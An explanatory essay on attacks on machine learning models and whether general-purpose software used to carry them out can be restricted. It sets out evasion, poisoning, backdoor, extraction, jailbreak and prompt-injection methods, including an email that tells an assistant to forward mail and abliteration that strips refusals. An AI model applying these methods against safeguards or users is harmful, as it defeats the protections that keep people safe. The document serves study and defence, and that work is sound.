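# General-purpose software in attacks on machine learning models, and the difficulty of restricting it

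## Attacks on machine learning models and the tools they use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and of defences against them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on example data. Nobody writes out the rules that such a program uses to tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. The field studies attacks that exploit this dependence on data, rather than mistakes in the code or stolen passwords. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

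Attacks on machine learning models usually require software. Researchers have written some of it specifically for attacks and put it online. Much of the rest is general-purpose software that people use to build models, fit curves, or write programs, and its makers did not intend it for attacks.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs, and another that printed spectacle frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else. If a classifier f gives an input x its correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, while the size of the change, ‖δ‖, stays under some limit ε. In a targeted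 attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Without the limit, anyone could get a different label by submitting a different photograph. The limit takes other forms in other fields; for example, a malware author trying to evade a detector has to change the program in a way that keeps it running.

Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. Spammers once sent Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam filter's training data so that later messages would get through. The filter was vulnerable because it kept learning from incoming mail. In a subtler kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them, and the trained model behaves normally except on images with the patch. Attackers can sometimes poison data without breaking into anything. Some large training sets are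 lists of web addresses, so a person who buys a lapsed domain on the list can change the content that later models download from it for training.

Model extraction is the copying of a model through its answers. Take a lender's website that asks for an applicant's income x₁ and debts x₂ and returns a probability p of approval, and suppose that the model behind it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest there is:

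log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The lender keeps w₁, w₂ and b secret, but each query gives the attacker one linear equation in those three unknowns. Three well-chosen applications are therefore enough to solve for the whole model, and a model of this type with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Researchers have extracted regressions, decision trees and neural networks from several commercial online services. Complex models are harder to extract. According to results cited by Vassilev and colleagues, exact extraction is impossible, and even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive to recover, though this kind of result describes the worst case. An attacker may still find a rough copy useful for rehearsing other attacks.

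Language models, which take in and produce text, have brought two further attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce what its developer meant it to withhold, such as an answer to a question that the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will process on the user's behalf. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one of the messages contains text meant to make the assistant forward the others to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attack overrides, the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. The NIST taxonomy also uses the term "direct" prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, and calls the email case "indirect". The email attack can work because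 instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, with nothing to mark which is which.

Nasr and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections are instances of a problem that researchers have studied for a decade under the name of adversarial examples. Whether the attack uses a doctored email or a sticker on a road sign, the attacker searches possible inputs for one that produces an output the system's owner did not want. Words can't be varied smoothly as pixels can, and skilled people still often beat automated methods against language models, which hardly ever happens with images.

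### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends a good deal on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's architecture, parameters and internal states. In the lender's case, this means knowing w₁, w₂ and b. For larger models, the main benefit is being able to compute the gradient. An attacker first chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the attacker wants. The gradient then gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the input changes, which shows the attacker how to adjust the input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has white-box access to it. Some definitions of white-box access, including that of Vassilev and colleagues, also require knowledge of the training data. They call an attack grey-box when the attacker knows,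 for example, the architecture but not the parameters.

Under black-box access with scores, an attacker can send inputs and receive numbers, such as the probability p from the lender's website. The attacker can't compute the gradient directly, but can estimate it by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the scores change.

An attacker with black-box access who sees only outputs learns even less. If the website returns just "approved" or "declined", each query shows which side of a line the applicant falls on, but not how far away the line is. No number of queries can distinguish a model with parameters (w₁, w₂, b) from one with (2w₁, 2w₂, 2b), because the two make exactly the same decisions. This hinders evasion less than one might hope, because the attacker only needs to cross the line and can search along it by trial and error. Recent methods need fewer queries to do this,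 and Vassilev and colleagues put the typical number for a successful black-box evasion at under a thousand.

An attacker who can see only a model's outputs may still use white-box methods by training or downloading a surrogate model to stand in for the target. The attacker creates an adversarial example using full access to the surrogate, then tries it on the real system. Such examples often work on both, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Hiding a model's parameters therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Some attackers never send the model anything directly and instead alter what it will observe, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, which requires access to the road.

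Researchers ask for a threat model before they believe a claim of security. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget. For example, a claim that a filter stops 99% of attacks means very little until readers know whether the attackers knew about the filter. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets, which makes it a much harder test than a list of older attacks.

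### The tools

Attack libraries are published collections of code written to attack models. The best known are CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A user supplies a model and some inputs, picks a method by name, and gets adversarial examples back. The people who write these libraries are mostly researchers, who publish them so that others can repeat experiments and test defences against the same attacks. Some libraries designed for protection also include attack code. TensorFlow Privacy, which helps developers train models without exposing personal data, includes attacks that try to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set. Developers can use these attacks to measure how much a model leaks.

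General-purpose tools are made for ordinary work. PyTorch is a deep-learning framework, software for building and training neural networks, and computing gradients is its core function. SciPy is a collection of numerical routines for scientists, including optimisers that search for the lowest point of almost any function. Optuna is a tuning program that proposes settings for an experiment, takes in the resulting score and uses it to propose better ones. These tools match the levels of access fairly closely. PyTorch can compute the gradients that white-box access makes available, while a program like Optuna can work from scores alone, without gradients.

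Optimisers like those in SciPy are older than any of the attack libraries. In 2013, the researchers who coined the term "adversarial example" found theirs with L-BFGS, a numerical optimiser that engineers and statisticians had used since the 1980s. SciPy includes a version of it. The attack library CleverHans appeared three years later, so attacks were already possible without attack libraries, whatever else those libraries add.

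Coding agents, the newest of these tools, are AI systems that write, run and revise code with little human help. They make it harder to distinguish attack tools from general-purpose software, because an agent may contain no attack code and still write some on request, by using PyTorch or working from a published paper. An attack library saves its user from having to program the attack, and a coding agent may do the same even where no library exists.

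### How MITRE ATLAS sorts them

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. According to the OECD's *MITRE Atlas*, the catalogue's contents come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system to test it. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with sixteen companies.

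The "Obtain Capabilities" entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) covers what an attacker collects before starting. In the July 2026 release, the entry's opening description still divides capabilities into those specific to attacks on AI and generic software that the attacker repurposes. Under "Adversarial AI Attack Implementations", MITRE names CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as research libraries that an attacker could use. Under "Software Tools", it places software designed for legitimate purposes and adds that such tools are "not necessarily AI-based themselves". A third heading, "Generative AI", dates from March 2025, but MITRE has not updated the opening description to reflect it. This heading covers language models that attackers obtain to help with various steps of an operation, from phishing messages to malicious commands, and is the closest of the three to coding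 agents.

MITRE's headings overlap more than the layout suggests. The entry on attack implementations ends with a remark that attackers may also use tools "not originally designed for adversarial AI attacks", which one would expect to find under "Software Tools". Attackers who obtain nothing ready-made are covered in a neighbouring entry, "Develop Capabilities", which describes people who build on existing libraries, implement ideas from public research papers, or design an attack for one particular victim.

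Attackers have long used ordinary software in conventional intrusions too. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of computer intrusions, lists such software and its licences alongside malware and exploits under *Obtain Capabilities*. But ordinary software can carry out more of an attack on a machine learning model. An intruder who uses a legitimate network scanner to break into a bank still needs a flaw to exploit, whereas an evasion attack needs a model and an optimiser, which is itself ordinary software.

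### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The term comes from export control, where governments apply it to goods with civilian and military uses. Taken literally, the definition is broad enough to include kitchen knives, so the term is informative only when one also asks how much legitimate use a restriction would prevent, and whether anyone could remove the harmful function while keeping the useful one.

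PyTorch is hard to restrict because its legitimate users include a large share of everyone who works on AI, and because the gradient computation used in attacks is also used to train models, so a version without it would be of little use to anybody. An attack library has far fewer users and a narrower purpose, but defenders need it too. Adversarial training, one of the few defences that Vassilev and colleagues consider resilient, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model the right answers to them. Stronger attacks make the resulting model more robust, so the defender needs good attack code. Unlike these tools, a coding agent can be trained by its developer to refuse some requests, though a tester and a thief may well ask for the same program.

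If ordinary software is enough for an attack, a government, publisher or developer might still usefully restrict attack code, the conduct of the people who use it, or access to models and coding agents. There is good evidence that general methods are enough for experts. Nasr and colleagues used general optimisation techniques (gradient descent, reinforcement learning and random search) and human testers to beat twelve published defences for language models, with an attack success rate above 90% against most of them. Most of those defences had originally reported rates near zero. The team stresses that it invented no fundamentally new attack, but its members were specialists, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who assumed ample computing power and tuned their methods to each defence. Their results don't show how far a less skilled attacker would get without ready-made code, and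 a restriction on attack code would have to be justified by its effect on such attackers.

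## How ordinary software carries out an attack

Training a neural network means changing its parameters to reduce a loss. An evasion attack changes the input instead, usually to increase the same loss. The developer and the attacker therefore both need the gradient of the loss, which any deep-learning framework can compute.

### Training and attacking

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, which is small when the model confidently gives x the label y. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples:

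minimise over θ: the average of L(θ, x, y)

The program computes ∇θL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and takes a small step against it:

θ ← θ − η ∇θL(θ, x, y)

The number η sets the size of the step, and the minus sign makes the loss fall. The program then repeats the step with other examples until the loss stops falling.

An attacker with white-box access leaves θ as it is and searches for a change δ to one input:

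maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. The limit lets every pixel of an image become a little lighter or darker, but none by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, search for δ by repeating one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

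The altered image after t steps is xₜ. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Taking the sign keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every pixel changes by the same amount, α, in whichever direction raises the loss. After a few steps, some pixels will have moved more than ε from their starting values, and the projection, Π, moves them back to that limit. The method is called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues used it because it was already "the standard method for large-scale constrained optimization".

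An attacker who wants the model to output a particular wrong label t can replace the correct label y with t and lower the loss instead of raising it. The update then has a minus sign, as in training.

Frameworks compute both gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss one layer at a time. To compute the gradient with respect to an early layer's parameters, the program must first compute the gradient with respect to that layer's output, which is the next layer's input. Training therefore already produces gradients with respect to the inputs of every layer after the first, and computing the gradient with respect to the image takes one more step of the same kind. In PyTorch, the user can request it in about one line of code by marking the image as requiring a gradient.

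A single gradient step can be enough to fool a model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient of a network's training cost function with respect to the image, then changed every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered with ε = 0.25, although people could still read them. Networks of this type misclassified about 1% of ordinary test images.

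### A linear example

A simple model shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs and computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means something else. A certain photograph scores +5, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.06.

The gradient of the score with respect to an input is that input's weight. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.06 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 6, to −1, so the model no longer detects a stop sign.

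If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose the direction of each change, each one still moves the score by 0.0006, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is 0.0006 × √10,000 = 0.06. The attacker needs a drop of more than 5, which is over 80 standard deviations, so no feasible number of random attempts will find one. The gradient-based attack changes every input by the same amount as this one, and the gradient supplies only the sign of each of the 10,000 changes.

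Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that aimed changes shift the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average size of the weights, and ε is the limit on the change to each input. That limit stays the same however many inputs there are. Random changes shift the score by an amount that grows only with √n. Aiming therefore has about a 100-fold advantage with 10,000 inputs, but only 10-fold with 100. This may be part of why images, which contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, are such easy targets.

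The rule holds exactly for the simplest real models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. After a one-step attack with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same thing to happen. The slope of a network's loss changes as the input moves, so the projected-gradient method recomputes the gradient at each step. Mądry and colleagues restarted this method from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. At least on the small image models they studied, an attacker didn't need a lucky starting point to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

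### The optimiser in the 2013 experiments

Adversarial machine learning began with models simpler than neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used a simple gradient-based method to evade several widely used kinds of classifier, including neural networks.

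The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the result that made the subject famous. They wanted the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label l, which is a hard problem to solve exactly. They solved an easier one, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates as follows:

minimise over x′: c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1

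The first term penalises distance from the original image x, and the second penalises any answer other than l. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the team searched for the value that gave the least visible change. They passed the whole expression to L-BFGS, which uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves and so usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. The version they used also accepts lower and upper limits on each variable, which kept the pixels within the range of a real image.

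Szegedy and colleagues used the optimiser L-BFGS both to train their digit classifiers and to find inputs that those classifiers misclassified.

The attack found a misclassified near-copy of every image tested, including photographs that a large network then labelled as ostriches. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that range from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. The attack's changes, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

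### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient can measure one. The method is called finite differences. The attacker raises one input by a small amount h, records the loss, lowers it by h, records the loss again, and divides:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here eᵢ means "input i and no other". The method needs only the model's scores, but it takes two queries for every number in the input. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Inception-v3, an image classifier whose inputs contain 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. One complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. With white-box access, backpropagation computes the same gradient with roughly as much computation as a few queries. Chen and colleagues made the score-based attack practical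 by updating a few pixels at a time and concentrating on the important ones.

The attacker doesn't need to measure the whole gradient. In the linear example, the attacker could raise one input by 0.06 and query the model, keeping the change if the score falls and lowering that input by 0.06 instead if it rises. Each query lets the attacker lower the score by 0.0006, so the score drops below zero after about 8,300 queries. If the weights have the same sign within each block of 100 neighbouring inputs, the attacker can change a whole block at once, lowering the score by 0.06 per query, and needs only 84 queries. This general knowledge of how such models treat neighbouring inputs cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 100, even though it doesn't reveal any of the weights.

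Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do something close to this with real networks, using random search, a method that dates from 1963. The program changes a randomly placed square of pixels, queries the model and keeps the change only if the loss has improved. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The team attacked three standard image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph and no pixel value changed by more than 0.05. The search failed on 0.3% of photographs for one classifier and on almost none for the other two. Successful attacks against the three classifiers took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average.

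They also tested a simpler version against one of the classifiers, which changed scattered pixels in random directions instead of changing squares. It succeeded just as often but took around 400 queries on average, compared with 73 for the full method. An attacker able to make the extra queries could therefore have used the simpler version.

Evolutionary methods also work. They make random variations on a candidate, keep the better ones and vary those in turn. *GenAttack* (2018) applied this kind of gradient-free optimisation to image classifiers, partly to avoid the two queries per pixel that finite differences require. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) took existing evolution strategies designed for other purposes, including one called CMA, and used them to vary blocks of pixels. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, an attack with CMA failed on at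 most 0.8% of photographs and used between 219 and 630 queries on average. Not every optimiser did well, which the 2019 paper attributes to the number of variables and the nature of the problem.

Random search sometimes succeeds where gradient attacks fail. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient around an input without moving the boundary between right and wrong answers by much, which is called gradient masking. A gradient attack then stalls, and the model looks more secure than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier of Mądry's against a kind of input change that its training had not covered. Its accuracy was 36% under projected gradient descent with 100 restarts, but 2.4% under random search, which had no access to the parameters.

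### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker can also avoid the cost of querying the target by working on a surrogate model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) describes gradient attacks on surrogates. These attacks are ordinary uses of a machine learning framework, and they run on the attacker's own computer, where the target's owner can't observe them.

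The linear example shows when changes computed on a surrogate also work on the target. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 95% of the inputs. The changes then push the target's score down on 9,500 inputs and up on 500. The net drop is 9,000 × 0.0006 = 5.4, so the score falls from 5 to −0.4. With 90% agreement, the drop is only 4.8 and the attack fails. If the attacker can change each input by 0.12 instead of 0.06, 71% agreement is enough. Transfer therefore depends on how similar the models are and how large a change the attacker can make.

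In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples made for one linear classifier caused an error rate of 87% on another that differed only in a training setting. The rates were much lower between two small neural networks of different sizes, at 20% in one direction and 7% in the other. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some examples also transferred to networks trained on separate data.

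In 2018, *GenAttack* called surrogates hardly feasible against large models because training one took too many resources. That objection has weakened now that people can download capable image and language models. It still applies where nobody has published a model similar to the target, and a surrogate too unlike the target may produce no attacks that work on it. The attacker can check this with a few queries to the target and use the answers to improve the surrogate.

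### Copying and poisoning with training code

Model extraction needs even less special software. To copy an image classifier, the attacker collects some unlabelled photographs, sends them to the target, and saves its outputs. The attacker then trains a new network on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning. Developers can use the same training program to make versions of their own models that are smaller and cheaper to run, a practice called distillation. To copy a logistic regression like the lender's, the attacker only needs to solve a few linear equations, which any numerical package can do.

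For a simple backdoor, the attacker needs a program that pastes a patch onto images and changes their labels. The victim then uses their own code to train the model on these images. A careful attacker will test the attack beforehand by training a model on the poisoned data, which also takes standard training code.

More elaborate poisoning turns into a search in its own right. The attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples P so that a model trained on the clean data D together with P does badly on some other examples V:

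maximise over P: L(θ*, V), where θ* minimises the training loss on D and P together

Evaluating this formula for each candidate P requires a complete training run, because each P produces a different trained model. Developers face a problem with the same structure when they tune a model's settings. They choose settings, train the model, measure the result on held-out examples and choose again. Biggio and Roli treat poisoning and evasion in one framework, in which the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes define an optimisation problem. Once the attacker has written down that problem, they can use general-purpose software to search for a solution.

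### Why nobody can remove the function

A framework that trains models but refuses to compute gradients with respect to inputs would be unattractive because too many people need those gradients. They help explain a model's decisions, for example by showing which pixels most affect a diagnosis from an X-ray. They are also used in image synthesis, where a program repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise its score for a label or style. This is almost exactly a targeted attack without the limit on visible change. Attacks can also use explanation methods. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that builds a saliency map, a standard way of showing which parts of an input matter, and uses it to pick the pixels to alter.

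Defenders need input gradients as well. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a single formula:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximise over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the attack and the outer part is training. By training on attacked digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut one kind of network's error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size instead, the error rates on attacked digits stayed at 86% and 90%. Random noise hardly changes the score in the linear example, which suggests that training on it teaches the network little about aimed changes. Against the stronger multi-step attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on digits, but only 46% on small colour photographs.

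A ban on input gradients would also be trivial to bypass. An attacker could add a first layer that only adds a number to each pixel, then tell the framework to train that layer while holding the rest of the network fixed. The layer's parameters are then the change δ. The framework would compute only parameter gradients, as it does whenever someone trains a model, and the result would be an adversarial example. Developers routinely train one layer and freeze the others when they adapt a model to a new task, so a framework could not forbid this without losing one of its most common uses.

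Tuning software such as Optuna raises a similar difficulty. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for open-weight language models against abliteration, an attack that edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. One published abliteration tool chooses its settings with a search algorithm from Optuna. The team, from J.P. Morgan, used the same algorithm to choose settings for their own defence and four competing ones. For each defence, the program ran 100 trials with different settings on one model of about seven billion parameters. It scored each trial from 0 to 1, combining resistance to five attacks with the quality of the model's answers and how much of its knowledge it kept.

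INSEP's best reported trial scored 0.949, compared with 0.864 for the default settings. The best trials of the other four defences gained between 0.11 and 0.33. These gains probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat, since each comes from a single training run picked from many, while the default scores average three runs. The team's main comparison of the defences uses default settings for all of them. Even so, a rule that kept Optuna from people attacking safeguards would have to leave it available to people strengthening them, who run the same search for a higher score instead of a lower one.

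### What the attacker still has to supply

This software doesn't provide access to a target. An attacker also needs the parameters, an account that permits enough queries, or a way to put an altered object where the system will observe it. The detail in the model's answers also matters. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, an attack by finite differences needs the model's numerical scores, because the predicted label alone doesn't give a loss to measure. In the linear example, suppose a website converts the score of +5 into a probability of 0.9933 and displays it as 0.99. Changing one input by 0.06 shifts the probability by about four millionths, so the attacker still sees 0.99 and learns nothing from changing inputs one at a time. Larger changes or a surrogate might still work.

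The attacker also has to choose a loss. If the same website shows the probability p to all its decimal places, the attacker does better to convert it into a score with log(p / (1 − p)), because when p is near 1, changes to the input barely move it but still move the score. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, which turns negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The choice is harder with language models, because the attacker wants an answer with a certain meaning and has to find a number that tracks it.

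An optimiser improves whatever number it receives, even if that number is a poor measure of the real goal. Brugere and colleagues had this problem when tuning defences. Scoring all five attacks in every trial would have taken too long, so their search used a faster measure that included only two. The INSEP model that ranked first on this measure scored 0.811 on the full test, worse than the default settings, while the excellent model ranked third. One competing defence improved by 0.30 overall, but its best version still had a harm score of 0.82 out of 1 under an attack left out of the search measure.

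An attack must also satisfy the constraints of its field. Altered malware, for example, must still run. Biggio and Roli discuss malware writers who manage this by adding code that never executes, which changes how the file looks but not how it behaves. This doesn't work against a detector that runs the file and observes its behaviour. An attacker therefore has to know roughly which features the detector uses before an optimiser can help, and must then encode the permitted changes in the search. General-purpose tools have no rule for what keeps malware working, so the attacker has to write one or test each candidate by running it.

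Skill in tuning is harder to define, but it greatly affects results. An attacker chooses the step size, the number of steps, how often to restart and when to switch methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on a digit classifier whose defence other researchers had already broken. A single run of projected gradient descent left the classifier with 62.4% accuracy, and someone who stopped there might have thought the defence was fairly good. The same method with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 4.1%, and one run of random search reduced it to 6.1%. A specialist would suspect gradient masking and change method after the first run, while a beginner with the same free software might give up. The researchers who beat twelve language-model defences likewise tuned general methods to each defence.

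## The case for restricting attack code

People who want to restrict attack code argue that many would-be attackers have little skill or time, and that modest obstacles are enough to stop a good number of them. They accept that specialists can write their own attacks, but they have in mind the beginner who runs a textbook attack, gets a poor result and gives up.

### What working code adds to a paper

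A paper on an attack usually gives the method and the results. Anyone who wants to use the attack still has to connect it to a target, choose a loss, format the inputs and find the mistakes in their own program. These mistakes are hard to find because a faulty attack often runs to the end without producing an adversarial example, which is also what happens when the target is secure. Tuning takes skill too, and a script can come with the step sizes and restarts that a beginner would get wrong.

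Saving labour matters even to people who could write the attack themselves. Suppose a seller would gain $500 by getting a photograph of a banned product past an online marketplace's image filter, and values an hour of work at $15. Rebuilding the attack from a paper would take 40 hours, or $600 of work, so the seller wouldn't do it. Running a published script would take one hour and leave the seller $485 ahead.

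OpenAI staff had a similar worry about text generators. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues expected that someone would eventually build a simple public interface for producing synthetic text in bulk. They compared it to the DeepFakes app, which let ordinary users make face-swapped videos, and to LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic. Both let people with few skills do harm using a technique that someone else had packaged.

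### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make the most careful argument for restraint in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress, so finding that publication helps attackers more is a reason not to publish, but not a decisive one. Most of their examples concern AI used against people, such as fake news and cloned voices, but the framework also applies to attacks on models.

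In the marketplace example, a graduate student has written a script that alters a photograph until an image filter no longer recognises the banned product in it. The script uses random search, needs a few hundred queries and works on most filters of the same general design. The student will publish a paper on it in any case and has to decide what to do with the code.

Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from one another. In this example, most sellers of banned goods could not write the attack code themselves, but a fraudster trained in machine learning could write something similar, because random search is an old method, and might then sell it to others. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard the common argument that another group will soon publish the same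 thing. If every author relied on that argument, everyone would publish, so they recommend asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

The second factor is whether attackers can use the research. They have to come across it and understand it, and the publication has to contain enough to act on. A seller would need weeks of work to use the student's paper, but only a photograph and an account to use the script. Attackers and defenders can also use each other's research. Sellers may learn what to avoid from a paper on a better filter, and the marketplace can use the script to generate altered photographs for training its filter.

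These factors imply that publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what is released. A deep scientific insight helps even very able attackers, who might never have had it, while code mostly helps less able ones, because the able can rebuild it from the paper. Suppose that 1,000 sellers want to beat the filter, of whom 50 could build the attack from the paper, another 300 could run a script with instructions, and 650 could do neither. Releasing the script would raise the number of capable attackers from 50 to 350, and releasing a one-click app might raise it to nearly 1,000.

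The remaining factors concern defenders: whether they would have known about the problem anyway, whether they can use the research, whether it will lead more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and whether they can get it to everyone who needs it. A large marketplace employs engineers who know that image filters have this weakness, since researchers have written about it for over a decade. It could write its own version of the script, so it gains little beyond convenience from the student's. A small shop that downloaded its filter and has one part-time programmer, like the 300 sellers, can run a test but not write one. If the student withholds the code from everybody, these shops lose a test they could have used.

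### Why a flaw in a model is hard to patch

Computer security researchers commonly publish the flaws they find, after giving the software's maker time to respond. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice suits software for reasons that may not apply elsewhere. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves.

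Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with physical locks. A method published in 2003 showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear engineering is even less like software, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They think much AI misuse is closer to the lock case than to software. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which can't be fixed with a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

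Their reason doesn't carry over directly to the marketplace, because its filter is software that the owner could replace overnight. But nobody knows how to build a replacement without the flaw. In the linear stop-sign example, the attack used the same 10,000 weights that the model used to recognise the sign, so there was no faulty line of code to delete. Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers of open-weight models also can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

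An attack method can therefore stay useful for much longer than a software exploit. If published code enables ten extra attacks a month, a patch after one month limits the total to ten, whereas a flaw that stays open for three years allows 360. The program tends to stay useful for longer than any one altered photograph or prompt it produces, because a developer can block that item within days of seeing it, but the program can generate another.

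### Forms of restriction, from delay to secrecy

Authors have several options between full release and secrecy. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together on AI policy, has collected many of them in its guidance on publication norms. It expects open publication to be the responsible choice in most cases. In its view, the alternatives make misuse less convenient and delay it, but don't prevent it permanently.

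Delayed release is the mildest restriction. Researchers hold back their code until a set date or an event, such as a working defence or the news that another group is about to publish. Other honest researchers then get the code late, and those who delay risk losing credit for their discovery. To protect that credit, the Partnership suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the paper that can later prove the paper existed without revealing its contents. A delay fails if someone else publishes first. It also fails if the date arrives and there is still no defence, which is a serious risk with attacks on models.

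Authors who delay releasing attack code can use the time to notify the developers of affected systems, though they choose whom to tell and the developers may not act. Other researchers still get the code, only later. Notifying developers works well when the attack exploits something specific to one company's product. When the attack works on a whole class of models, there may be hundreds of developers to notify, along with an unknown number of people running downloaded copies, and warning them all comes close to publishing the attack.

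Researchers can send attack code only to people who ask for it and seem trustworthy, instead of publishing it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles built for research on detecting them, did this with its larger model for several months before releasing it to everyone. The researchers have to judge strangers by their emails, which few are trained to do. They may refuse a student who isn't at a well-known university, or a critic who hopes to show that the attack doesn't work. Recipients can also pass the code on, and the researchers can't take it back.

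A gated repository formalizes the same choice. A platform holds the files, users log in and accept terms, and a maintainer or committee approves them under published rules. Someone has to appoint that committee. For early access to new models, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board", partly so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing access. A similar board could handle attack code, though it would add paperwork and delay. The platform records who downloaded what, which may discourage careless sharing, but one dishonest user could still leak the code.

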